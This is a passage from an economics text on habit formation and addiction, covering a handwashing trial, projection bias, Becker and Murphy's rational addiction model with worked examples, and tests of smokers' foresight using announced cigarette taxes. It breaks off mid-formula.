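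Suppose x is 1, b is 0.1, σ is 0.25, d is 0.2 and β is 0.9, and that she has never washed with soap. If she washes only once, the future benefit is worth about 0.32 to her, which is less than the effort of 1. If she will wash every day from then on, the first wash is worth 1.125, because the stock also makes all the later washes easier, so she should start. A myopic woman never starts on her own, because she considers only the immediate effort of 1. But if someone pays her to wash for long enough, her stock will rise above 4 and she will then continue unpaid.

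The example also suggests a way to test for foresight. If the effort of washing varies from day to day, a foresighted woman will accept more effort today when she expects to wash more often later. News of a future reward should make her wash more now, whereas a myopic woman should not react until the reward arrives.

### Estimates of the strength of habit

Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of habit strength from 81 published studies. The estimates averaged 0.4 overall, 0.6 in studies of national aggregates and 0.1 in studies of individuals or households. The gap between the two kinds of study was still 0.5 after they controlled for 30 features of the studies. For the woman who raised her consumption by 10, the aggregate average implies that she eventually keeps 4 of the gain, and the household average implies that she keeps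 9.

Selective publication probably does not explain the disagreement. In *Habit Formation in Consumption*, an earlier version with 567 estimates, Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2015) found no publication bias. They also found larger estimates for external habits than for internal ones, and weaker evidence for habits in higher-frequency data.

The aggregate estimates may be too high. Economists infer habits from national consumption's sluggish response to news about income, but consumption would also respond sluggishly if people revised their plans only occasionally. The household estimates may be too low. In 2000, Karen Dynan found no evidence of habits in data on households' food spending, but Loewenstein and colleagues point out that consumers who form strong habits without foreseeing them would not adjust their spending in the way her test can detect. John Muellbauer had argued in 1988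 that myopic habits should be visible in comparisons between people but not in spending over time, and he concluded that the evidence favoured myopia.

Migrants let economists observe habits without assuming foresight, because they bring tastes formed under one set of prices to a place with different prices. Atkin (2013), in *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India*, modelled households that come to favour the foods they ate as children. People in each region end up preferring the foods that grow well there, since those foods used to be cheap. When the region opens to trade, the prices of these foods rise, so people are less well fed in the short run than standard models predict.

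Atkin's *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India* models habit without subtraction. In one version, set out in the appendix, utility from two foods such as rice and wheat is $\theta\,u(c_r) + (1-\theta)\,u(c_w)$, and habit puts a larger weight on the familiar food. With logarithmic utility, a budget of 100, a wheat price of 1 and a rice price of 1.2, a migrant from a rice region with θ = 0.7 buys 58 units of rice and 30 of wheat. A local with θ = 0.3 buys 25 of rice and 70 of wheat, almost 8% more food for the same money. A larger θ raises the utility of someone who will eat more rice than wheat and lowers it for someone who will eat less, so a foresighted parent who expected to move to a wheat region would start cooking wheat early.

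*The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2013) compares migrants between Indian states with their new neighbours. The worst affected were couples who had both migrated to a village where their preferred foods were relatively expensive. They would have consumed 7% more calories if they had shared their neighbours' tastes. At the time of the surveys, 64% of Indian households ate less than the calorie standard behind the official poverty line, so people were giving up calories for their habits when many households already had too few. *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India* (Atkin, 2013) reports that the effect disappears only two generations after the move.

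Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012) found something similar for packaged groceries in the United States, where a brand's market share often differs a lot between states. When a household moves to another state, about 60% of the gap between the two states' buying patterns closes at once, because the shops, prices and advertisements are different. The rest takes more than 20 years to halve, which corresponds to a d of at most about 3.5% a year.

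These studies establish that past consumption has a long-lasting effect on choices, but they do not show that the effect is a subtractive habit. A migrant who grew up with rice may keep eating it partly because they know how to cook it, which Stigler and Becker would call consumption capital. The studies also do not show whether anyone foresaw the effect.

### Do people prepare for a habit?

Hussam and colleagues tested foresight directly in a trial with 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal. Almost all the families owned soap, but only 14% of mothers said they used it before eating. Some households received a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of each press. Some of these also received regular reports on their dinnertime handwashing ("monitoring"), and others received the reports and a ticket for each day they washed, which they could exchange for household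 goods.

Both treatments increased handwashing. Households with only a dispenser used soap at 36% of dinners, those with reports at 45%, and those with tickets at 62%, according to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*. The earlier version of the paper, *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017), found that former ticket households were still 22.5 percentage points ahead of dispenser-only households in the month after the tickets stopped, and 12 points ahead in the next two months. The American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022) reports that the lead later vanished but came back the next winter, when the former ticket households washed nearly twice as much as the others. A stock that only fades at a constant rate cannot produce such a return. The cough and cold season seems to have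 acted as a cue.

To test for foresight, surveyors told some randomly chosen households in advance that monitoring would begin on a particular date, which they circled on the family's calendar. A myopic household would have no reason to react before that date. The households that were told washed their hands at a larger share of dinners before monitoring began than households that did not expect it, by 5.2 percentage points. The difference was 8 points, or 39%, in the last three weeks before the date.

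A second group learned in advance that its tickets would triple, but it did not react to the news. Hussam and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the reward. The extra tickets raised washing by only 2 to 5 points, and the effect faded soon after the extra tickets stopped, so the group had little to prepare for. This is consistent with the theory, but it leaves the monitoring result as the only positive evidence of foresight.

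The monitoring result has other possible explanations. Families might have thought that monitoring had already begun. The researchers consider this unlikely because surveyors repeated the start date at each visit and showed a video with questions to check understanding. Talk of monitoring might also have kept people thinking about soap. Washing in the waiting households jumped on the days when surveyors came and then fell back, which looks like the effect of a reminder. But it also jumped in households with only a dispenser, though by less. Once monitoring began, the households that had prepared washed slightly more (3.1 points), but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether preparing helped.

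J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports that in a later trial in schools and homes, entertaining hygiene lessons made children wash more at school but less at home, so that they washed less in total. Getting them to wash more at home likewise reduced washing at school. If every wash added to a single stock of habit, washing more in one place should have made it easier in the other. The children may instead have treated one wash as a substitute for another, or the habit may be tied to a particular place and time of day.

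### Projection bias

The handwashing families foresaw that a habit would form, but they may still have underestimated it. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people usually predict the direction of a change in taste correctly and its size too conservatively. They call this projection bias. If a person's present habit is h′ and her future habit will be h, she predicts that her future utility from consuming c will be

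$$\tilde u(c, h \mid h') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,h) + \alpha\,u(c,h').$$

When α is 0, the agent has the foresight of Ryder and Heal's planner, and when α is 1, she is as myopic as Pollak's consumers. When α is between 0 and 1, she expects to get used to things, but less than she really will.

In one of the clearest demonstrations, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for a set time the following week. Among those who would be hungry then, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if they were also hungry when asked, but only 56% did if they had just eaten. Among those who would be full, the figures were 42% and 26%. Both the hungry workers and those who had just eaten allowed for their future state, but their current state still influenced them. Treating these percentages as measures of utility, which is crude, gives an α of about 0.42 for those who had just eaten and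 about 0.31 for the hungry ones.

Evidence on slower changes supports the same conclusion but is easier to dispute. Only 15% of American high-school students who smoked occasionally expected that they might be smoking five years later, but 42% were. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that overconfidence about self-control could explain part of this gap.

A simple example shows how the bias affects spending. A woman has 180 to spend over three years. She earns no interest, does not discount the future and starts with no habit. Her utility each year is the logarithm of c − 0.5h, where c is her consumption that year and h is her habit, which equals the previous year's consumption. The table shows her spending each year, with net consumption (c − 0.5h) in brackets. The last column measures the harm as the share of the budget that a person with full foresight could lose and still be as well off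 as she is.

| Projection bias | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 34 (34) | 57 (40) | 89 (60) | 0% |
| Partial (α = 0.5) | 43 (43) | 61 (39) | 76 (46) | 2% |
| Complete (α = 1) | 60 (60) | 60 (30) | 60 (30) | 13% |

The woman with partial bias plans to spend 59 in the second year. When the year comes, she is used to a higher standard of living than she had expected, so she spends 61 and saves less than she intended. Loewenstein and colleagues prove for three periods that plans shift in this direction when people are building up a habit and have utility functions of the usual shapes. They also find that such people come to value income more than they had expected, and suggest that this may lead people to work more or retire later than planned.

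Strotz's planner breaks his plans because his preferences change as a date approaches. A person with projection bias has consistent true preferences, but she breaks her plans because she mispredicts those preferences. When wealth falls, her habit weakens more than she expects, so she saves more than she planned, whereas Strotz's planner still saves less than he planned. A person with projection bias may learn general rules, such as never to shop for food when hungry, without noticing her error on any particular occasion.

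When someone chooses her habits deliberately, the bias leads her to acquire too few good ones and too many costly ones. In the handwashing example, a woman with no stock of washing sees only the share 1 − α of the future benefit. Starting was worth 1.125 against a cost of 1, so she won't start if α is above 0.11. With a luxury habit, she overestimates the gain instead. A woman with complete bias expects the rise from 100 to 110 to bring a lasting gain of 10, when half of it will fade, so she takes up the habit too readily. Once she is used to 110, she is too reluctant to go back because she expects a lasting loss of 10, though half of that would fade too.

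People sometimes make better forecasts when prompted to think carefully about how they adapt. Peter Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson found that this moved healthy people's estimates of life with a serious illness closer to patients' own reports. A free trial can also help someone choose a habit that becomes more enjoyable with time, because it lets her decide after her tastes have begun to change.

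The formula for projection bias is the weighted average the opera-goer might have used to judge her season ticket, with α in place of λ. But λ was the weight she thought her present tastes should have, while α measures her mistake in predicting her later tastes. Her choice of ticket cannot distinguish the two. Asking her what she expects to enjoy next year might, because that forecast can be wrong.

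## The rational addiction model

Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) argues that a person can become addicted even if she has no projection bias, meaning that she correctly predicts how much a drug will change what she wants. It claims that most addicts, including heavy ones, are people of this kind, who look ahead, have stable preferences and follow a consistent plan. The model adds the craving missing from Stigler and Becker's account of euphoria, by letting past use increase the value of another dose.

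### The stock and the full price

Utility at each moment depends on an addictive good c, on ordinary consumption y and on a stock S left by past use of c:

$$u_t = u(y_t, c_t, S_t), \qquad \dot S_t = c_t - d\,S_t.$$

Time is continuous here, so $\dot S$ is the rate at which the stock changes. A person maximizes lifetime utility,

$$U = \int_0^T e^{-\rho t}\,u(y_t, c_t, S_t)\,dt,$$

where $e^{-\rho t}$ does the work that $\beta^t$ did before. She pays for both goods out of her wealth and earnings, and her earnings may also depend on S, since heavy drinking can cost people their jobs. She can spend money on shrinking the stock as well. Becker and Murphy show that she will spend more on this the larger her stock is.

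The full price of a dose is its market price p minus the value q of the stock it leaves behind. For a harmful good q is negative, so the harm adds to the price. If she lives long and her ρ equals the interest rate,

$$\Pi_t = p_t - q_t, \qquad q_t = \int_0^\infty e^{-(\rho+d)k}\,v_{t+k}\,dk,$$

where v is the yearly value, in money, of one more unit of stock. Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs 5 and each unit of stock costs a smoker 1.5 a year in health and earnings. With d at 0.2 and ρ at 0.3, the later harm of one packet is 1.5/0.5 = 3, and its full price is 8. If her ρ were only 0.05, the harm would be 6 and the full price 11. For a beneficial good the future effect is subtracted, so patience makes it cheaper. Becker and Murphy therefore expect drug addicts and alcoholics to be people who care mostly about the present, and joggers and religious people to be the opposite.

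### When use leads to more use

The full price tells us how much a person consumes, but not whether consuming more now will make her consume more later. To answer that, Becker and Murphy first let her choose the best y for every combination of c and S. They then approximate what is left by a quadratic function, in which p is measured in units of utility:

$$F(c,S) = a\,c + b\,S + \tfrac12 F_{cc}\,c^2 + \tfrac12 F_{SS}\,S^2 + F_{cS}\,cS - p\,c.$$

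$F_{cc}$ is negative because each further dose adds less than the one before. $F_{SS}$ is negative too, which for a harmful good means each further unit of stock does more damage than the last. $F_{cS}$ measures craving, the amount by which one more unit of stock raises the value of a dose.

Suppose a user finds that her stock is one unit larger than she expected, and she leaves her plans as they are for the moment. Another dose is now worth $F_{cS}$ more to her. But it would also add to a larger stock, so it would do more harm later. After k years the unexpected unit has shrunk to $e^{-dk}$, the dose has shrunk by the same factor, and she discounts the result by $e^{-\rho k}$. The value of another dose has therefore changed by

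$$F_{cS} + \int_0^\infty e^{-(\rho+2d)k} F_{SS}\,dk = F_{cS} + \frac{F_{SS}}{\rho+2d}.$$

If this is positive she will use more, which gives the condition

$$(\rho+2d)\,F_{cS} > -F_{SS}.$$

The condition means that the extra craving has to outweigh the extra future harm. This is Ryder and Heal's adjacent complementarity, and Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if and only if it holds. Craving alone is enough only for someone so short-sighted that ρ is infinite. The condition doesn't depend on whether the stock is good or bad for her overall, so it applies to both jogging and heroin.

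A potential addict does not necessarily use more and more. To keep her stock one unit above a steady state, she has to consume d more units a year. If she did so, another dose would be worth more or less than at the steady state by

$$d\,F_{cc} + F_{cS} + \frac{F_{SS} + d\,F_{cS}}{\rho+d}.$$

If this sum is negative, she doesn't want to consume enough to maintain the larger stock, and it drifts back. Multiplying by ρ + d and dividing by $F_{cc}$, which reverses the sign, gives the stability condition:

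$$B = d(\rho+d) + \frac{F_{SS}}{F_{cc}} + (\rho+2d)\frac{F_{cS}}{F_{cc}} > 0.$$

The first two terms are positive and come from the fading of the stock, her growing satiation and the mounting harm. The last term is negative when there is craving. The steady state is stable as long as craving is too weak to outweigh the rest. On her best plan, the gap between the stock and its steady level changes at the rate

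$$g = \tfrac12\left(\rho - \sqrt{\rho^2+4B}\right),$$

and she consumes d + g more for each extra unit of stock.

If $F_{cc} = -1$, $F_{SS} = -0.05$, $d = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.3$, then adjacent complementarity requires $0.7F_{cS} > 0.05$, and $B = 0.15 - 0.7F_{cS}$.

| Craving, $F_{cS}$ | $0.7F_{cS}$ | B | Extra yearly use per extra unit of stock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.115 | −0.02 | No addiction |
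| 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.09 | Stable addiction |
| 0.22 | 0.154 | −0.004 | 0.21 | Unstable steady state |

A user has to consume 0.20 more a year to maintain one more unit of stock. With craving at 0.15, she consumes 0.09 more, so a chance rise in her stock dies away, though it takes 6.3 years to halve instead of the 3.5 years it would take if her consumption did not respond. With craving at 0.22, she consumes slightly more than 0.20, so the gap between her stock and the steady state grows by 1.4% a year. A small fall below the steady state would grow in the same way until she abstained.

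### Patience and age

If $F_{cS}$ is now 0.1, the left side of the first condition is 0.07 for someone with ρ = 0.3. This exceeds 0.05, so she is potentially addicted. For someone with ρ = 0.05, the left side is 0.045, so she is not. The two women crave the good equally and suffer equally from it, but the impatient one discounts the growing harm more heavily, so her craving outweighs it.

Stigler and Becker had ruled out time preference, but Becker and Murphy use a weaker idea of rationality that allows any constant ρ, however large. For readers who dislike this, they add that someone who does not discount the future but has only n years to live behaves roughly as if her ρ were 1/n. In the example the threshold is ρ = 0.1, so a woman with thirty years left escapes addiction and one with eight years left does not. Other things equal, old people should become addicted more easily, though people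 who live to be old are less likely to have had a strong harmful addiction.

Drug use might also cause impatience. In Orphanides and Zervos (1998), *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour*, past consumption makes people discount the future more. Short-sighted addicts and far-sighted abstainers can then coexist even if they started out equally patient. An observer who finds that addicts are impatient therefore cannot tell whether impatience led to the addiction or resulted from it.

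### Thresholds

With a quadratic F, the model has only one steady state. If that steady state is unstable, a user either quits or increases her use for as long as the approximation holds. To get an addiction that levels off, Becker and Murphy add a negative term in S³, so that adjacent complementarity weakens as the stock grows. The model then usually has two steady states with positive use. The lower one is unstable and acts as a threshold, and the higher one is stable.

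Suppose the threshold is a stock of 10 and the stable level is 40. With d at 0.2, a person must consume 2 units a year to stay at the threshold and 8 to stay at the stable level. Anyone slightly below 10 drifts down to zero and anyone slightly above it drifts up to 40, so few people will keep using small amounts. Becker and Murphy see this two-peaked pattern in cigarettes and cocaine. Drinking is spread more evenly, which they attribute to alcohol not being addictive for many people. The pattern is weak evidence for the threshold, because differences in how much people like smoking could also divide them into smokers and non-smokers.

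A temporary shock can have a permanent effect if it carries someone over the threshold. Take a soldier who would never have used heroin at home but uses 5 units a year under the stress of war. Counting in yearly steps, his stock is 5 after one year, 9 after two and 12.2 after three. If he goes home after two years, he gradually stops. If he goes home after three, he ends up using 8 units a year although the stress is over. (A soldier with foresight would also consider the length of his tour when deciding how much to use.)

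According to Satel and Lilienfeld, military physicians estimated that nearly half of the Army's enlisted men in Vietnam had tried opium or heroin, and that 10 to 25% of them were addicted. Becker and Murphy cite follow-up research in which most addicted veterans gave up drugs after they returned, while many did not and others turned to alcohol. The model is consistent with all of these outcomes, but it could not have predicted who would stop without a measure of each man's stock and threshold.

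The rational addiction model has more trouble explaining why small lapses lead to relapse. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, points out that if abstinence is the best plan for a time-consistent person, a minor slip will almost never cause a relapse. With the threshold at 10, a former user who slips and raises her stock from 0 to 1 is still far below it, so she returns to abstinence. Yet many former addicts fear such a slip. Dong explains this fear by dropping time consistency. Her consumer always favours the present, and keeps her use low only because she expects to give up all restraint once she crosses a line. Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse*, keep constant discounting and instead add random relapses that become more likely as the stock grows, so their model assumes sudden relapses rather than deriving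 them.

### Stopping at once

If craving is strong enough, even a careful planner will stop abruptly. F is concave only if $F_{cS}^2$ is at most $F_{cc}F_{SS}$. Concavity means that a mixture of two plans is worth at least the average of their values. In the table's example, craving reaches the limit at about 0.224, and above that a moderate plan can be worse than either extreme.

Here is a case in which it is. Suppose a user's yearly utility, after subtracting what the drug costs, is

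$$c + 0.5\,cS - 0.5\,c^2 - 1.5\,S,$$

and she can take at most 1.6 units a year, with d at 0.2 and ρ at 0.3 as before. If her stock is 4, giving up for good and taking 1.6 for good are both worth −12 to her over her lifetime. Taking 0.8 a year, just enough to keep her stock at 4, is worth −13.1. A small rise in price or fall in her stock is then enough to move her best choice from 1.6 straight to zero. Heavy use now only makes sense as part of heavy use later, so once she plans to stop she has no reason to taper off. Caulkins, Feichtinger and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple equilibria and indifference-threshold points in a rational addiction model*, study such points, where two quite different plans are equally good.

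Becker and Murphy infer that strong addictions end only "cold turkey", and that quitting this way takes no special willpower because the long-term gain exceeds the large short-term loss. An addict may delay quitting while she looks for a way to reduce that loss, and may try chewing gum or a clinic without success. They interpret a smoker's claim that she wants to quit but can't in the same way as a single person's claim that she wants to marry but can't. In their view, each will act when she finds a way to make the long-term gain exceed the short-term loss.

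The model needs a second stock to explain binges. In Becker and Murphy's example, eating builds up a craving, which fades quickly, and weight, which falls slowly and reduces the desire to eat. Craving drives eating up until weight gain gradually brings it down. The craving then fades, and eating stays low until the person has lost enough weight for the cycle to start again. A person with perfect foresight would go through this cycle deliberately, which is perhaps the least believable implication of the paper.

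### Permanent and temporary prices

The model's predictions about prices require only adjacent complementarity, which is not enough on its own to produce thresholds. If a user expects a high price next year, she expects to use less then, so a dose today is worth less to her. A permanent price rise therefore reduces today's use more than a temporary one. The response to a permanent rise also grows over time as her stock of past consumption shrinks.

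In the example with craving at 0.15, a permanent price rise of 1 (in units of utility) makes her cut her yearly use by 1.22 at once and by 2.22 in the long run. If the rise will last only a year, her first cut is 1.07. If she learns of a permanent rise a year ahead, she cuts back by 0.15 immediately. With craving at 0.05, where there is no addiction, the same permanent rise reduces her use by 0.96 at first and by 0.87 in the long run. In this case, a one-year rise causes a slightly larger first cut than a permanent one.

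The long-run effect of a permanent price change on steady use is

$$\frac{dc^*}{dp} = \frac{d(\rho+d)}{F_{cc}\,B},$$

which becomes larger as B approaches zero. Stronger addiction thus makes steady users more responsive to price in the long run, contrary to the common belief that addicts hardly respond at all. Thresholds can add to the effect. If a fall in price moves the threshold from 10 down to 6, everyone with a stock between 6 and 10 who would have given up becomes a heavy user instead. Becker and Murphy accordingly expect a short police campaign to reduce drug use much less than severe penalties that people expect to last.

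The most useful of these predictions is that consumers respond to an announced price rise before it happens, because Pollak's myopic consumers would not react until the price changed. Economists have based many tests of the model on this prediction.

### Would unhappy addicts be unhappier without the drug?

Critics such as Gordon Winston objected that Stigler and Becker's theory implies that addicts are happy, when real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that many people become addicted because they are unhappy. A divorce or a death can lower someone's utility while making a drink more valuable to her. She would be even unhappier if someone stopped her from drinking.

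Suppose that bereavement and the drinking that followed have left the user in the cold turkey example with a stock of 5. The rest of her life is worth −13.4 to her if she goes on using 1.6 a year, and −15 if someone makes her stop. The rest of life is worth 0 to a woman who never started and has no stock. So the addict is much worse off than the woman who never started, and forcing the addict to stop would make her even worse off.

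This result holds for any optimizer. The addict could plan to quit, so if she chooses another plan, quitting must be worse by her own utility function. Removing the plan she chose therefore cannot help her by that measure. Whether it could help her at all depends on whether her utility function, and her use of it, are the right standard for judging her welfare.

Foresight is the assumption most open to doubt. The smoker in the earlier example pays 5 for a packet of cigarettes that later causes her harm equivalent to 3. If a packet is worth 7 to her, she should not buy it, because the price and the harm total 8. But if she foresees only half of the harm, she expects a total of 6.5, so she buys the packet and ends up worse off by 1. A ban would leave her better off by her own standard.

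Even a smoker with perfect foresight could buy a packet that she had decided against the day before, if her plans were inconsistent in Strotz's sense. This could happen if later harm counted for only half as much on the day itself. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, gave smokers preferences of this general kind. Their model still predicts forward-looking behaviour, but the best cigarette tax is at least a dollar a packet higher than in the rational addiction model, because the tax should also reflect the harm that smokers do to themselves.

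Evidence that smokers look ahead cannot establish Becker and Murphy's claim about welfare. Demand for commitment is better evidence on that question. The addict in their model might pay for treatment that shrinks her stock, but she would never pay for a medicine that only made the next dose less pleasurable. Dong notes that addicts commonly take medicines such as naltrexone, which reduce the utility of consumption, or enter residential clinics to limit their use.

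The claim also requires stable preferences. If the drug changed the function u(y, c, S) itself instead of only adding to S, the woman who says she would be unhappier without it would be judging by a utility function that the drug gave her. She might be happier without it according to her earlier function.

Finally, the addict in this model has no reason to regret drinking, although many addicts say they do regret it. She may wish that her husband had not died, but she knew what drinking would do to her and would make the same choice again in the same circumstances.

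### Learning too late

Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, keep stable preferences and consistent planning but drop the assumption that people know how a drug will affect them. It harms some people more than others. Everyone starts with a belief about her own risk and revises it correctly as she gains experience. In the version that Climaco and Ramos, in *Questioning rationality*, set out, utility is

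$$u(c_t, y_t) + \kappa\,\eta_t\,v(c_t, S_t).$$

Here u is the immediate enjoyment and v is the harm, such as craving, depression or illness. κ is 1 for people who are susceptible and 0 for everyone else, and nobody knows her own κ in advance. $\eta_t$ is 1 when a harmful episode occurs and 0 otherwise. The probability of an episode is zero for someone who has never used the drug and rises with the stock. A user learns from a single episode that she is susceptible, but she can't conclude that she is safe just because she hasn't had one.

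Suppose a woman thinks she has a 20% chance of being susceptible. She uses 3 units a year, a fifth of her stock fades each year, and a susceptible person's yearly chance of an episode is 3% for each unit of stock. Her stock is 3 after the first year, then 5.4, 7.3 and 8.9. In the fifth year it passes 10, the threshold above which stopping will no longer be worthwhile if she turns out to be susceptible. A susceptible person has a 44% chance of getting through the first four years without an episode. If she has no episode in those years, she correctly lowers her estimate that she is susceptible from 20% to about 10%. She is therefore most confident that she is safe just before her stock passes the threshold.

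Starting can still be reasonable for her. Suppose casual use is worth 5 over a lifetime to someone who is not susceptible. A susceptible person loses 5 if she discovers her susceptibility in the first four years and 30 if she discovers it later, for an average loss of about 16. If she believes her risk of being susceptible is 20%, trying the drug is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 16, or about 0.8, so she tries it. If she believed the risk was 30%, trying it would be worth about −1.3, and she would abstain and never learn her type. If 30% is the true figure for people like her, she tries the drug only because she is too optimistic. Orphanides and Zervos conclude that susceptible people who believe "it could not happen to them" are the most likely to develop harmful addictions.

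Such an addict can regret having been unlucky, having found out too late, or having started with too low an estimate of her risk, even if her tastes have not changed. The opera-goer's trial took only one evening, whereas learning about a drug by using it builds up the stock that makes it hard to stop.

Becker and Murphy's claim still partly holds after this change. Bose and Makris (2010) observe in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption* that once past use has proved costly, the user knows the true costs and faces the same problem as in the 1988 model. If her stock is below the threshold, she stops. If it is above, she continues and uses more, and forcing her to stop would make her worse off even though she regrets having started. Someone who knew the true risk could have helped her before her first dose. Climaco and Ramos therefore see the model as support for public information and minimum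 ages for buying addictive goods.

But information about health may not be enough. Bose and Makris describe a smoker who knows exactly what smoking does to her health but not where her cravings come from. A cigarette seems to help her concentrate before a deadline, and she can't tell whether that need comes from the work or from her earlier smoking. She can find out only by experimenting, so even with perfectly rational beliefs she may smoke occasionally, try to give up and fail. On this account, a campaign should tell smokers how cigarettes create cravings, since they already know that smoking damages their health.

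## How well rational addiction fits behaviour

Becker and Murphy's model predicts that a smoker who learns in March that cigarettes will cost more from September will start to cut down in March, while a myopic smoker would change nothing until September. Past smoking affects both smokers, so economists can distinguish them only by their behaviour between the announcement and the price rise.

### Regressing smoking on its own past and future

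Economists first looked for this kind of foresight in yearly sales figures. Suppose the stock fades completely within a year, so that it equals last year's consumption. In the quadratic version of the model, a smoker's best plan then satisfies

$$c_t = k + \theta\,c_{t-1} + \beta\theta\,c_{t+1} - \frac{p_t}{D}, \qquad \theta = \frac{F_{cS}}{D}, \qquad D = -F_{cc} - \beta F_{SS},$$

where k is a constant and D is positive. Craving makes θ positive. Foresight adds the term in next year's consumption, which drops out for a myopic smoker, and dividing the coefficient on the future by the coefficient on the past gives β. Take θ = 0.4, β = 0.9 and a price rise that everyone expects and that lasts one year. If it reduces smoking by 10 packets that year, it also reduces smoking by 4.8 packets the year after and 4.4 the year before. In this version of the model, the cut beforehand is always β times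 the cut afterwards.

Running this regression directly would be misleading, because a fashion for smoking that lasts several years raises consumption in all of them, which looks like craving and foresight even if smokers have neither. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, therefore used only the part of past and future consumption that prices could explain. Using yearly cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985, they found that people bought fewer cigarettes when the price was going to be higher the next year. The long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response, so a tax raises much less extra revenue in the long run than at first.

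Their 1990 working paper estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduced consumption by about 4% at first and 7.5% eventually. A 10% rise lasting one year reduced it by about 3% that year, 1.5% the next year and 0.6% the year before. The last two figures imply a discount factor β of only 0.4, or a rate of time preference of 150% a year. Someone that impatient would not lend 100 for a year unless she got 250 back. So even if the estimates do show foresight, they imply that smokers look barely a year ahead.

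Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, then applied the same method to milk, eggs and oranges and found that it classified all three as rationally addictive. This can happen simply because consumption persists from year to year. Suppose that each year's milk consumption differs from its average by 90% of last year's difference plus a random shock. No one craves milk or looks ahead, but the best estimate of this year's figure from last year's and next year's gives each a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.5. An economist who used these weights in the equation above would find strong craving and a β of 1.

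Using prices to isolate part of the variation is supposed to prevent false positives. But in simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that they were still likely whenever consumption changed slowly from year to year, or when even a little of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Some common statistical choices, such as using more price variables than the method needs, also made false positives likely.

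The milk result is stronger evidence against the regression than against the theory. Economists can also write a smoker's best plan as a rule that links her consumption to last year's consumption and to prices, with no term for next year's consumption. When they estimate that rule instead, milk drinking looks like a habit without foresight, while smoking still fits rational addiction.

Gruber and Koszegi found that legislatures had enacted only 8 of the 160 state cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more in advance, so in most cases smokers would have had to predict a tax change before it was enacted to respond to next year's price. When they repeated the 1994 analysis with taxes in place of prices, the effect of next year's tax had the wrong sign over the original period. Allowing each state its own trend also reversed the sign. If taxes rose most in the states where smoking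 was already falling fastest, future taxes would be correlated with low consumption today even if nobody anticipated them.

### Taxes that smokers knew were coming

Gruber and Koszegi devised a better test. They searched legislative records for the date each tax increase became law and the date it took effect. In 68 cases, the two dates were at least a full month apart. During that time, smokers could know about the increase but did not yet have to pay it.

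Sales figures are unsuitable for this purpose because people stock up. Before California raised its cigarette tax from 10 to 35 cents in January 1989, monthly sales rose from 6.7 packets per person in November to 8.7 in December, and then fell to about 6. Stocking up takes foresight, but people would do the same with a good that isn't addictive, such as flour. To measure smoking itself, the researchers used birth certificates, which recorded whether the mother smoked and how much. These covered about four million births a year from 1989 to 1996. The women smoked an average of 1.9 cigarettes a day, including the five in six who did not smoke.

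Women smoked less once a tax increase became law. The estimate implies that an announced rise of 25 cents reduced smoking by about 4.5% before it took effect, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The result held up under the checks that had overturned the earlier findings. Early price increases do not explain the drop. For example, after Alaska enacted a 70-cent tax in May 1997, to start in October, the price rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth. The reduction depended on the size of the tax rather than on whether there was one, which suggests that women had not just become less willing to admit to smoking while a tax was in the news.

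This is good evidence against pure myopia, at least among new mothers, who are not typical smokers. The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the model. About half of the eventual reduction came before the tax took effect, whereas in the earlier numerical example of a stable addiction, a year's notice of a permanent price rise brought forward only 7% of the eventual cut (0.15 of 2.22). That example was not fitted to real smokers and the new estimate is imprecise, so the estimate neither refutes the model nor closely confirms it.

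### Looking ahead without keeping to the plan

Foresight does not imply that people keep to their plans. Gruber and Koszegi gave the smoker in Becker and Murphy's model present-biased preferences, so that at each date she maximizes

$$u_t + \varphi \sum_{k \ge 1} \beta^k u_{t+k}.$$

The extra weight φ, between 0 and 1, reduces the importance of all future costs and benefits. (Economists usually write β for this weight and δ for the ordinary discount factor.) The packet in the earlier example costs 5 and does later harm of 3. If it is worth 7.8 to the smoker and φ is 0.9, she decides the day before not to buy it, because its total cost is 8. On the day, she counts the later harm as only 2.7, so the total cost to her falls to 7.7 and she buys it. A tax of 0.3 would make her keep to her plan.

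A time-inconsistent smoker also reacts to announced taxes. She gives the future less weight, but still some, so if she expects to smoke less once the tax takes effect, she has less reason to keep up the habit now. The best way to detect φ would be to compare responses to taxes one month away, two months away and so on. Gruber and Koszegi worked out this comparison but could not carry it out, because their estimate was too imprecise to divide by length of notice. They say that they did not prove time inconsistency.

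The two models nevertheless recommend different taxes. On top of the harm to other people, which is all that a tax should cover in rational addiction, a sophisticated present-biased smoker should pay

$$\tau = (1-\varphi)\,H\;\frac{1-\beta(1-d)(1+m)}{1-\beta(1-d)\left(1+(1-\varphi)m\right)},$$

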